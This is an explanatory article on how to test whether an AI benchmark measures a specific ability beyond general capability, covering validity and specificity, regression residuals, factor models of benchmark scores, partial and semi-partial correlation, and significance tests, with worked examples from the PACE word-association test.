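# Validity and Specificity: Testing Whether a Benchmark Measures More Than General Capability

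## Two questions to ask of a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare AI models. Most benchmarks are named after an ability, such as reasoning or creativity, but their scores may not reflect that ability. To argue that they do, researchers usually show that models with high scores on the benchmark also have high scores on a better-established measure of the same ability. But strong models do well on nearly everything, so two benchmarks can rank models in much the same order while having nothing in common beyond general capability, the overall strength that makes some models better than others on most tasks. Validity and specificity are a pair of numbers used to tell whether a benchmark and the established measure have more in common than general capability.

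PACE, a word-association test, shows the difficulty. In *Deep Associations, High Creativity*, Qiu and Hu (2025) give a language model a seed word, ask it for three associations, and have it extend each into a chain of 20 words. Each word need only follow from the one before, so a chain from "rock" might run through stone, pebble, beach, sand and hourglass. A program then measures how far apart in meaning the words in each chain are and averages the distances over 110 seeds. The test is based on an old psychological theory that creative people make more remote associations. It is cheap because no human has to grade anything.

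To show that PACE measures creativity, Qiu and Hu compared its ranking of 30 models with the models' creative-writing ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The rank correlation was 0.739, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. But PACE also correlated at 0.660 with Arena's overall ranking and, over 23 models, at 0.505 with MMLU-Pro, a hard exam of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. Qiu and Hu interpret the higher correlation with creative writing as a sign that PACE captures creativity better than it captures general performance. They may be right, but a difference of 0.08 over 30 models is weak evidence, and it doesn't show how strongly PACE would correlate with creative writing among equally capable models.

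### Scores, constructs and pools

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In its example, GSM8K, the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems, the metric is an exact match with the right answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The score is only the share of problems a model gets right, so the claim about reasoning is an interpretation of that share.

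Psychologists call the attribute named in such an interpretation a construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as a postulated attribute of people that we assume test performance reflects. The same definition works for models. Creativity and general capability are constructs, which we cannot observe directly. A GSM8K score is not a construct, because we can observe it directly.

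To correlate two benchmarks, a researcher picks a set of models, the model pool, and looks up two scores for each. Every model is one data point. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, list such scores for dozens of models. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, has 22% on MMLU-Pro and a creative-writing rating of 1144 on Arena. Claude 3 Haiku has 42% and 1214, GPT-4o 75% and 1423, Claude Opus 4.6 89% and 1467. Plot all 40 models that have both scores and the dots lie close to a rising line: the Pearson correlation, written *r*, is 0.87. Pearson's *r* is 1 when the dots fall exactly on a rising straight line, −1 when they fall exactly on a sinking one, and about 0 when there is no straight-line trend. (The rank correlation that Qiu and Hu used is the same calculation done on ranks instead of scores.)

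This correlation describes the whole pool of tested models rather than any one of them, so it can change if the pool changes. Adding questions to a benchmark makes each model's score more precise but doesn't add data points. With ten thousand questions and twenty tested models, the correlation is still calculated from twenty points.

### Validity and specificity

Schapiro and colleagues asked whether PACE and similar word tests predict the creative work that models produce. Their set-up uses three measures. The test, *X*, is the measure whose meaning is in question, here PACE. The target benchmark, *Y*, represents the ability that the test should predict, here Arena's creative-writing rating. The capability proxy, *Z*, is an observed measure that stands in for general capability, which nobody can observe. Here it is accuracy on MMLU-Pro.

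Validity, *v*, is the Pearson correlation between test and target across the pool, with nothing removed. It measures whether models that do well on the test also do well on the target.

Specificity, *s*, is the correlation between the test and the part of the target that the capability proxy does not predict. The question is whether models with high test scores tend to score higher on the target than their capability would predict.

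For PACE and the Arena creative-writing rating, *v* was 0.71 and *s* was 0.41, so some of the correlation remains. For another word test in the same study, they were 0.62 and 0.15. The pool had 55 models from ten providers, but few benchmarks cover all of them. Arena's creative-writing rating covered 54, while another target covered only 20, of which 18 also had an MMLU-Pro score. With so few models, a sizeable correlation can appear by chance, so Schapiro and colleagues test every value of *v* and *s* for significance.

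### Regression and residuals in a five-model example

Measuring specificity requires splitting the target score into a part that capability predicts and a part that it does not. Linear regression does this by fitting the straight line that predicts the target score from the capability score with the smallest sum of squared errors. Each model's error, its actual score minus its predicted score, is called its residual.

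Here are five invented models, with two invented tests that both purport to measure creative writing.

| Model | Capability proxy (*Z*) | Target (*Y*) | Target predicted from *Z* | Residual | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 48 | 44 | +4 | 50 | 65 |
| 2 | 50 | 44 | 52 | −8 | 45 | 33 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 50 | 48 |
| 4 | 70 | 76 | 68 | +8 | 65 | 75 |
| 5 | 80 | 72 | 76 | −4 | 90 | 79 |

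The least-squares line through these points predicts a target score of 12 plus 0.8 times the capability proxy. Model 2 has a proxy score of 50, so the line predicts 52. It actually gets 44, so its residual is −8. Model 5 writes well, with a score of 72, but its residual is −4 because the line predicts 76 for a model that capable. We use a least-squares line because its residuals always have exactly zero correlation with the capability proxy. If a test correlates with the residuals, a straight-line relation between the target and the proxy therefore can't explain that correlation.

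Test A and Test B are equally valid, since each correlates with the target at 0.77. But Test A's correlation with the residuals is 0.00, while Test B's is 0.57. The highest score on Test A, by far, goes to model 5, which is the most capable of the five but writes worse than its capability would suggest. The lowest score on Test B goes to model 2, which falls furthest short of its prediction. Test A would be a serviceable way to guess which models write well, but only because it tracks general capability, as a chemistry exam would.

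(Five models are far too few for a real study. Over five points, a correlation of 0.77 does not reach the usual threshold of statistical significance.)

### What the two words mean elsewhere

Both names already have other meanings. In psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational measurement, "validity" now means much more than a correlation. Shepard (2016) reports what she calls a consensus definition, from the standards that the American educational and psychological associations publish jointly: validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of test scores for a given use. Under this definition, no test is valid in itself, and a correlation with a target benchmark is one piece of evidence among many.

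The narrower sense is the older one. *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* reports that by the 1920s psychologists described a test as valid for any criterion it estimated accurately. Cronbach and Meehl would have called Schapiro and colleagues' *v* "concurrent validity", their term for a correlation with a criterion measured at about the same time. They also quote the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who had already dismissed the test–criterion correlation as "too coarse" and obsolete. The narrow sense is still useful, so from here on "validity" means the raw correlation unless otherwise noted.

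The term "specificity" can cause worse confusion. In medicine it means the true-negative rate, the share of healthy people whom a diagnostic test correctly clears, which is unrelated to the quantity described here. Factor analysis, a method that explains many correlated scores by a few common factors, uses the term "specific variance" for the reliable part of a score that no other score in the analysis shares. That is nearly the reverse of what *s* measures, because *s* is high only when the test and the target share something that the capability proxy misses. A test that measures some oddity nothing else measures could have high specific variance and a specificity of zero.

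### The psychometric ancestry

The worry about rival explanations is at least seventy years old. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much a student's palms sweat when he is told he has failed a psychology exam. They remark that the correlation needs no defence if the test is used only to predict sweating. But the claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because the test might equally measure academic ambition. In their example, the test also correlates at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, which makes it fairly safe to rule out ambition as an explanation.

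PACE faces the same problem, with creativity in place of anxiety and general capability in place of ambition. Cronbach and Meehl could rule out ambition because the relevant correlations were negligible. General capability is harder to rule out, because PACE's correlations with broad measures of it run from 0.5 to nearly 0.7. Cronbach and Meehl also warn that a criterion may be no better than the test it is supposed to validate, and this applies to target benchmarks too. Votes on Chatbot Arena, for example, are imperfect evidence about creative writing.

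Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, set two requirements for a measure. It should correlate with other measures of the same trait (convergent validation), and it should not correlate too highly with measures of traits from which it is meant to differ (discriminant validation). Their example is a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936, alongside a test of "mental alertness", meaning roughly general mental ability. In the part of his data that they reprint, three social-intelligence subtests correlate with one another at 0.23 to 0.31 and with the mental-alertness subtests at 0.29 to 0.48. The social-intelligence subtests had, if anything, more in common with general ability than with each other, and Campbell and Fiske conclude that the data wholly fail to establish social intelligence as a separate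 dimension.

Qiu and Hu's comparison of 0.739 with 0.660 is a discriminant check of this type, since it compares two correlations. Specificity goes further by removing what capability predicts from the target before correlating. The closest earlier idea is incremental validity, which Lee Sechrest proposed in 1963. *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment* (Hunsley and Meyer, 2003) summarises his position that a test meant for practical use has to improve on the predictions people can already make from information they routinely collect. At a minimum, it should add something to a brief case history, simple biographical facts and a short interview, and ideally also to simpler and cheaper tests. For AI models, an MMLU-Pro score is the equivalent of this routinely collected information.

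Sechrest asked the practical question of whether a new test is worth giving. Schapiro and colleagues used the same kind of calculation as evidence of what a test measures, and Hunsley and Meyer mention psychologists who have done the same. A test can serve one of these purposes but not the other. Test A in the table, for example, would be useful to someone without capability scores, but it would still be a poor measure of creative writing.

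### How often benchmark authors check

Bean and colleagues give the best available picture of current practice. With 29 expert reviewers, they reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences up to 2024. They found some evidence of construct validity in 53.4% of the articles, but the bar was low, since an argument that the design captures users' intentions better than earlier designs could count as evidence. Only 35.2% compared their results with those of other benchmarks for similar phenomena, the minimum that a validity figure requires, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.52 over 46 articles). The review also leaves out benchmarks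 that AI companies release without peer review.

Bean and colleagues recommend both convergent and discriminant checks, but their review of 445 articles does not include a count of those that tested whether a benchmark's scores reflected anything beyond general capability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both checks to 56 existing benchmarks.

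## How general capability inflates the correlation between two benchmarks

A one-factor model shows how strongly two benchmarks correlate when general capability is all they have in common. It treats every score as a part that depends on general capability, *G*, plus a part that belongs to that benchmark alone. For a test *X* and a target benchmark *Y*:

*X* = *aG* + *e*

*Y* = *bG* + *f*

We first standardise *X*, *Y* and *G* by rescaling each to have a mean of 0 and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1 across the model pool. The loadings, *a* and *b*, are then the two benchmarks' correlations with *G*. The leftovers, *e* and *f*, contain luck and any skill that only one of the benchmarks needs. We assume that *e* and *f* are uncorrelated with *G* and with each other.

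The correlation between two standardised scores is the average of their product over all models. Multiplying out (*aG* + *e*)(*bG* + *f*) gives *abG*² and three terms that contain a leftover. Those three average to zero and *G*² averages to 1, so the correlation is *ab*. If *X* has a loading of 0.8 and *Y* has a loading of 0.9, they correlate at 0.72. PACE's validity against Arena's creative-writing rating was 0.71. A word test that had nothing to do with creativity could reach the same figure if it and the rating both tracked capability this closely.

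### Adding something else in common

Now suppose that both benchmarks also depend on a more specific ability, *S*, which has no correlation with *G*. If their loadings on *S* are *c* and *d*, the same multiplication gives a correlation of *ab* + *cd*. Very different mixtures can produce the same total:

| Loadings on *G* | Loadings on *S* | Due to *G* | Due to *S* | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
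| 0.8 and 0.9 | 0 and 0 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.3 and −0.3 | 0.81 | −0.09 | 0.72 |

In the second row, a good part of the correlation comes from the specific ability. In the third, whatever else helps on one benchmark slightly hurts on the other, but the correlation doesn't show this because general capability raises both scores.

We can't distinguish these cases from a single correlation, but a larger set of benchmarks can help. If three benchmarks have loadings *a*, *b* and *c* on *G* and nothing else in common, their correlations are *ab*, *ac* and *bc*, and we can solve for the loadings (*ab* × *ac* ÷ *bc* = *a*²). Four benchmarks have six correlations but only four loadings, so the one-factor model can fail to fit. Factor analysis extends this to any number of benchmarks. If two benchmarks also share a specific ability,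 they correlate more than their loadings on *G* predict.

*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) finds one general factor across the benchmarks it analyzes, but some pairs correlate more than that factor predicts and others less. MMLU, the older and easier version of MMLU-Pro, correlates with GSM8K more than predicted, probably because MMLU also contains mathematics questions. HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, correlate with each other less than predicted.

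### The same benchmarks in a wider pool

The correlation also depends on how much the models differ in capability. If each unstandardised score is *G* plus independent noise with a variance of 1, and *G* has variance *V* across the pool, then each score has variance *V* + 1. The two scores share only the variance *V*, so their correlation is *V*/(*V* + 1). Doubling the standard deviation of *G* from 1 to 2 raises *V* from 1 to 4 and the correlation from 0.5 to 0.8. The benchmarks haven't changed, but their loadings have risen from 0.71 to 0.89, so loadings also depend on the pool of models.

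Wide pools also make related benchmarks harder to tell from unrelated ones. Suppose that half of what we called noise is really a specific ability that both benchmarks measure. The correlation becomes (*V* + 0.5)/(*V* + 1), which raises it from 0.50 to 0.75 in the narrow pool but only from 0.80 to 0.90 in the wide one. This assumes that models in the wide pool don't also differ more in the specific ability.

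In practice, some benchmarks cover a much wider range of model capability than others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, points out that METR's time-horizon measure, which estimates the length of task a model can complete, has scores for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any benchmark would put models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking could more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

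Changing the pool of models can even reverse a correlation. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) analysed the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on six benchmarks. Scores on MATH (competition problems) and MuSR (reasoning puzzles told as stories) have a rank correlation of about +0.5 over all 4,576 models, but −0.64 over a subset of 188 models with more detailed results. Their own checks suggest that model size is not the main reason for the reversal, although Sha and Zhao attribute most of it to size. Adjusting for size, measured by number of parameters, lowers the correlation in the full pool only to +0.32 and barely changes it in the subset. The choice of the 188 models, which over-represents well-known ones, probably matters more. Some correlations are much steadier, such as the one between MMLU-Pro and BBH (a set of difficult reasoning tasks), which is at least 0.88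 in all seven subsets that Sha and Zhao tried.

### How strong the common factor is

Researchers often summarise a set of correlations by its first principal component, the weighted sum of the benchmark scores that varies most across models. The component's share of the total variance measures how well one number can represent all the scores. If *k* benchmarks all correlate at *r*, the share is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. Four benchmarks with no correlation would still give 25%, so the share is hard to interpret without knowing the number of benchmarks. Factor analysis, which sets aside the variance specific to each benchmark, gives somewhat lower percentages for the same data.

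The best-known study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024), compared the scores of 591 models from a public repository on 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.73 and a range from 0.35 to 0.99. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. For comparison, human cognitive tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and their general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance.

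The contrast with people is partly due to the tests. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, so they shared a source and a multiple-choice format. Six of the 12 had more than 500 questions each, which reduces the noise in their scores. The other six had only about 30 to 50, and the mean correlation among them was 0.63. But newer data from other benchmarks look much the same. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), the first component of a set of frontier models' scores explains 79.4% of the variance.

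Whether one factor is enough is less clear. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) argued for three, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. They analysed 29 models of the GPT-3 generation on 27 tasks, which correlated at 0.56 on average. The three factors explained 82% of the variance. But 29 models are very few for 27 tasks, and the solution fitted poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.95. A second, Bayesian analysis gave similar groupings. The factors also correlated with one another at 0.22 to 0.51, and larger models tended to score higher on all three.

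Ilić and Gignac expected four group factors beneath the general one, for reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. That model failed. The model that fitted had the general factor, a weaker factor combining knowledge and reading, and three pairs of tests that shared something beyond these factors.

The largest study, *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), supports a similar picture. It compared six possible structures for the answers that more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard gave to individual questions. Hardy and colleagues preferred a "bifactor" structure, the model with *G* and *S* above, with a separate *S* for each benchmark. It distinguished right from wrong answers in held-out data better than a general factor alone did (0.95 against 0.90 on a scale where chance is 0.5). They conclude that the general factor is real and stable but can't account for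 the data by itself. Even the bifactor structure left some correlations between questions unexplained.

The 4,000 models in Hardy and colleagues' study provide far fewer than 4,000 independent data points, because many are fine-tuned copies or blends of the same few base models. The study's later analyses adjust for this. Ilić and Gignac addressed the same problem by discarding 85% of their original 3,862 models.

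Epoch AI's study of 15 benchmarks is probably the most useful comparison for judging a validity figure. It sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. Sharing a category thus adds only about 0.11. A creativity test that correlates at 0.7 with a creativity benchmark predicts it about as well as a coding benchmark predicts mathematics scores. These numbers are rough, since some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, and Epoch AI warns that wide ranges of release dates explain some of the high correlations. Its analysis *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also reports one dominant dimension, with a second component in the remaining variation.

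### Whether the common factor is weakening

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compiled published scores for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 and calculated the first component separately for four periods. These are the results for MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval, a coding test:

| Period | Models | Mean correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
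| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

With the graduate-level science test GPQA Diamond included as a fifth benchmark, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods. Krakauer's explanation is that AI companies at first all relied on larger models and more data, so every ability improved together, and then began to specialise. The last period includes the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a long series of steps before answering.

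The decline is plausible but far from established. Four models are too few for any significance test on four benchmarks, and in the analyses that Krakauer could test, no second component was significant. A ceiling effect could also explain the decline. Between the two middle periods, the average score on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80%. As scores bunch up near the maximum, the models differ less, *V* shrinks, and correlations fall even if no company has specialised. However, Sha and Zhao find something similar in a much larger pool. Their measure, effective dimensionality, is 1 if a single component has all the variance and *k* if *k* components have equal amounts. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, it is about 1.6 among upper-middle models and 2.7 among the strongest.

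The decline is not visible when models from all periods are pooled. When Krakauer added models one at a time in order of release, the first component's share on the four benchmarks stayed above 90%. To remove the effect of time, he also regressed each benchmark on release date and kept the residuals. Over the 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks, this lowered the first component's share from 90% to 77%. The residuals still correlated at 0.71 on average, and all ten correlations were positive. So the general improvement of models over time accounts for part of the common factor, but most of it remains among models of the same age.

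Krakauer also concludes that abilities trade off against each other, but this result needs more caution. After subtracting the first component itself from the five benchmarks, he finds that seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, with a mean of −0.24. The subtraction more or less forces correlations like these. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so what is left of each model's scores must add up to about zero, and a model that is above expectation on one benchmark has to be below it on others. Five such remainders with equal variances would correlate at −0.25 on average, whatever the models were like. The two correlations that stay clearly positive, between MATH and GPQA Diamond (0.59) and between GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53), are more informative.

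### Counting dimensions in questions or in averages

The number of dimensions a benchmark seems to have also depends on whether the analysis uses category averages or individual questions. Sha and Zhao show this with the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models can use software tools. The second component explained 26% of the variance when they analysed average scores in the leaderboard's 20 categories, but only 5% when they analysed 1,000 individual questions. They conclude that averages can make a benchmark look more varied than it is.

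But their figures for MMLU-Pro show the opposite pattern. Its 14 subject averages have an effective dimensionality of 1.1, while its individual questions have 6.8. This pattern is more natural, because averaging reduces noise. Suppose the noise in a single answer has a variance of 9 and *G* has a variance of 1. Two answers then correlate at only 0.1. Averaging 100 questions cuts the noise variance to 0.09, and two such averages correlate at 0.92. Much of the apparent variety in what single answers measure is therefore noise.

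BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, is the extreme case, with an effective dimensionality of 29 when analysed task by task. But only about eight components exceed what Sha and Zhao get from randomly shuffled data, and only two or three reappear reliably when they split the models into halves. The tool-use benchmark probably differs because an analysis by category gives a small, unusual category as much weight as a large one. One of its categories correlates negatively with most of the others.

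Validity and specificity use whole-benchmark scores, where most of this noise averages out. Averaging makes the scores more precise, but it also leaves little noise to weaken the correlation that the common factor creates between benchmarks.

### Why one component need not mean one cause

We would expect a strong first component if a single ability drove all the scores, but also if no such ability existed. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this argument about human intelligence in 1916, after Charles Spearman proposed a general factor to explain why people's test scores correlate.

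Thomson proposed that each test draws on a sample of many small, independent abilities, and that tests correlate because their samples overlap. Suppose there are 100 equally important abilities, and one benchmark uses 64 of them and another uses 81, both chosen at random. The benchmarks will share about 52 abilities, and their correlation will be 52 divided by the square root of 64 × 81, which is 0.72. The one-factor model with loadings of 0.8 and 0.9 gives the same correlation. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two models, because the correlation between every pair would still be the product of two loadings. A factor analysis would yield one general factor, even though the benchmarks draw on 100 separate abilities.

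Krakauer lists other explanations that psychologists have proposed for such correlations, including mutualism, in which abilities that start out separate help each other grow. He also gives some that are specific to AI. Companies train their models on overlapping internet text, design each model to improve on earlier ones, and work towards the same well-known benchmarks. Any of these could raise many scores together without a general ability causing the rise.

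Model size is another possible explanation. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in factor analyses of benchmark scores is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters, which is a design choice and not an ability. He proposes a model in which size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores, and reports that it fits better than ordinary factor analysis and removes the dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac's earlier data suggest that size is only part of the explanation. The number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with their general factor, which leaves about 70% of the factor's variance unexplained by a linear relation with size. They leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or just achievement, meaning how much a model has learned from its training.

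Anything that varies across the pool of models and raises both scores will inflate their correlation, whether it is one ability, many small ones, model size or a later release date. But a researcher who wants to remove this inflation has to choose a specific measure to control for, and the residual will depend on whether that measure is model size, release date or an exam score.

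## Removing capability with partial and semi-partial correlation

Once a researcher has chosen a capability proxy, calculating specificity takes one regression and one correlation:

1. Collect scores on the test (*X*), the target benchmark (*Y*) and the capability proxy (*Z*) for the same models.
2. Regress the target on the proxy and keep the residuals.
3. Correlate the residuals with the unadjusted test scores.
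4. Check whether the correlation is larger than chance would plausibly produce with this many models.

The first step usually excludes some models. Schapiro and colleagues took MMLU-Pro scores from a public leaderboard, so a model with no entry there is included when calculating validity but not specificity. For LiveIdeaBench, a benchmark of scientific ideas, this reduces the pool from 28 models to 22. Across the study, many of the models without an entry are small versions of larger ones, such as GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 nano. A difference between *v* and *s* can therefore come partly from using different sets of models. Calculating both on only the models that have all three scores is safer.

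### Specificity from three correlations

We can also calculate specificity without the individual scores if we know three correlations. One is the validity, *v*. Another is the capability loading of the target, *R*, which is the correlation between the target and its prediction from the proxy. With a single proxy that rises with the target, *R* is just the correlation between the two. The last is *a*, the correlation between the test and the proxy. (In the one-factor model, *a* was the test's loading on general capability itself.)

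Standardise all three measures, as before. The regression line then has a slope of *R*, so a model's residual is *Y* − *RZ*. The average product of the test and the residual is *v* − *aR*, and the variance of the residual is 1 − 2*R*² + *R*², or 1 − *R*². Dividing the first by the square root of the second gives the correlation:

*s* = (*v* − *aR*) / √(1 − *R*²)

As in the one-factor model, the product *aR* is the correlation that capability alone would produce. The numerator, *v* − *aR*, is therefore what remains of the observed correlation after removing capability, provided that the proxy measures capability perfectly. If *v* is smaller than *aR*, specificity is negative, and models with high test scores tend to do worse on the target than their capability predicts.

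In the earlier example with five invented models, *R* was 0.89 and both tests had a validity of 0.77. Test A's correlation with the proxy is 0.86, and 0.86 × 0.89 = 0.77, so capability accounts for all of its validity. Test B's correlation with the proxy is only 0.57, so capability accounts for 0.57 × 0.89 = 0.51 of its validity. Dividing the remaining 0.26 by the denominator gives a specificity of 0.57.

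### Removing capability from the target, the test or both

Specificity removes capability from the target and leaves the test alone. Researchers can also remove it from the test alone or from both, and the results are easy to confuse because all three have the same numerator. Britto, in *Letter to the editor*, gives the standard formulas for partial and semi-partial correlation. In the notation used here, they are:

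| Capability removed from | Usual name | Formula | PACE example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | Semi-partial correlation (specificity) | (*v* − *aR*) / √(1 − *R*²) | 0.34 |
| Test only | Semi-partial correlation (its square is the gain in *R*²) | (*v* − *aR*) / √(1 − *a*²) | 0.22 |
| Both | Partial correlation | (*v* − *aR*) / √((1 − *R*²)(1 − *a*²)) | 0.45 |

The last column uses Qiu and Hu's correlations for PACE, which are 0.74 with Arena's creative-writing ranking and 0.66 with its overall ranking. We can treat the overall ranking as general capability. For the target's capability loading, we can take Schapiro and colleagues' correlation of 0.87 between Arena's creative-writing rating and MMLU-Pro. Capability alone would then produce a correlation of 0.66 × 0.87 = 0.57 between PACE and creative writing, which leaves 0.17 of the 0.74. Dividing this remainder by √(1 − 0.87²) = 0.49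 gives a specificity of 0.34. Dividing it instead by √(1 − 0.66²) = 0.75 gives 0.22, and dividing it by both gives 0.45.

This calculation is only an illustration, because its three inputs aren't comparable. Qiu and Hu's figures are rank correlations over 30 models, while 0.87 is a Pearson correlation over 40 models in another study. The capability measures also differ: 0.66 uses Arena's overall ranking and 0.87 uses MMLU-Pro. If we replace 0.66 with the 0.505 that Qiu and Hu found for MMLU-Pro over 23 models, the specificity rises from 0.34 to 0.61. Schapiro and colleagues calculated 0.41 directly from their own scores. Specificity is this sensitive because it depends on a small difference between two larger numbers. With *R* at 0.87, an error of 0.05 in *v* changes *s* by 0.10.

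### What each coefficient tells us

The square of specificity, 0.11 in the example, is the share of the variance in PACE scores explained by the part of creative writing that capability doesn't predict. The PACE scores keep all their variance, including any that comes from capability, so a test that mostly tracks capability can't have a high specificity.

Removing capability from the test alone shows how much the test would improve a prediction of the target. The square of the resulting coefficient is the gain in *R*², the share of the target's variance that a regression explains. In the example, capability explains 76% of the variance in creative-writing scores, and adding PACE raises this to 81%, a gain of about 0.05. This gain is the usual measure of incremental validity.

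The partial correlation measures how strongly test and target are related among models with the same proxy score. Its square is 0.20, so PACE accounts for a fifth of the 24% of variance that capability left unexplained. This is about 5% of the total variance, the same gain as before.

Specificity and partial correlation can differ a lot. Suppose capability accounts for 90% of a test's variance, and the part of creative writing that capability doesn't predict accounts for the other 10%. The test's partial correlation with creative writing is 1, because it perfectly ranks equally capable models by creative writing. Its specificity is only 0.32, because most of the differences in its scores come from capability. The test would be very useful for comparing models of similar capability, but across models of widely varying capability, its scores would mostly reflect that variation.

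Partial correlation is also the natural choice when neither measure is meant to validate the other. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses it to check whether the tasks in a single benchmark measure different things. Across 45 models, the 78 pairs of tasks have an average correlation of 0.66. Controlling for general ability, measured as each model's mean score on the remaining tasks, lowers the average to 0.09. But a substantial correlation remains for the seven pairs whose tasks the benchmark's designers had grouped into the same family, which average 0.38, compared with 0.07 for the other pairs.

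The name "semi-partial correlation" doesn't show which variable a researcher has adjusted. In most regression work, it means removing the control from the predictor, which here corresponds to the test. *Built structures influence patterns of energy demand and CO2 emissions across countries*, for instance, uses the term this way and interprets the square of the correlation as the gain in *R*². A reader who knows that convention could easily misread Schapiro and colleagues' 0.41 for PACE as a gain of 0.17.

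Software can cause the same mistake. Kim's *spcor*, a function for the statistics language R, removes the control only from the second of two variables, so the target has to come second when computing specificity and the test has to come second when computing incremental validity. Some R packages report the gain as a share of all variance (0.05 for PACE), and others as a share of the variance the controls left unexplained (0.20). The paper *partR2*, which describes one such package, also points out this difference.

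### Incremental validity in practice

In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) use the gain in *R*² to test whether machine-translated MMLU can stand in for benchmarks written in the target language. For each of seven pairings, they fit two regressions over 29 models. The first predicts the native benchmark score from model size and a reading-comprehension score in the same language. The second adds the translated MMLU score as a predictor, and the gain is the resulting increase in *R*².

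The size of the gain is hard to judge without knowing how much variance was left to explain. On a collection of Estonian school exams, model size and reading comprehension already explained 0.954 of the variance. The translated benchmark added only 0.024 to that, but this was about half of the remainder, which corresponds to a partial correlation of about 0.72. On a set of questions about Swedish people and events, the gain was larger, at 0.035, but it wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.24).

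A positive gain also isn't evidence by itself. As Thellmann and colleagues note, the gain can't be negative in the data used to fit the regression, because least squares can always give a useless predictor a weight of zero. In practice, even random numbers improve the fit a little. With 30 models and one proxy, a worthless test would explain 1/28 of the leftover variance on average, which is a gain of about 0.009 in the PACE example. Squaring also hides the sign, so coefficients of −0.22 and 0.22 give the same gain. The coefficient or the regression weight is therefore worth reporting alongside the gain. Thellmann and colleagues report the weight, with an interval from repeatedly resampling the models.

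### Testing for significance

To test a specificity against zero, Schapiro and colleagues calculate

*t* = *s* √((*n* − 2 − *k*) / (1 − *s*²))

where *n* is the number of models and *k* is the number of proxies. The quantity *n* − 2 − *k* is the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information left after fitting. An ordinary correlation has *n* − 2, and each proxy costs one more. If the PACE example came from a single pool of 30 models, it would have 27 degrees of freedom and *t* would be 1.86. The two-sided *p*-value is then about 0.07, just short of the usual threshold of 0.05.

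However, the partial correlation of 0.45 gives a *t* of 2.60, with a *p*-value of about 0.015. The standard formula for this *t* has the same form, with the partial correlation in place of *s*. The two results conflict even though they concern the same hypothesis. All three coefficients in the table are zero exactly when *v* equals *aR*, so evidence that one is nonzero is evidence that all are.

Britto makes this argument about the formula that Schapiro and colleagues use, which is in Kim's R package. Following a standard regression textbook, he replaces 1 − *s*² with the share of the unadjusted variable's variance left over after regressing it on the other two variables. For specificity, that variable is the test, so the share is 1 − *a*² − *s*². The *t* for the PACE example then becomes 2.60, as it should.

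Schapiro and colleagues' version is conservative, because its *t* is never larger than the standard one. When the test correlates with the proxy at 0.66 and the pool has 30 models, their nominal 5% threshold works more like a 1% threshold. The specificities they report as significant would also be significant with the standard *t*, and some they report as non-significant might be too.

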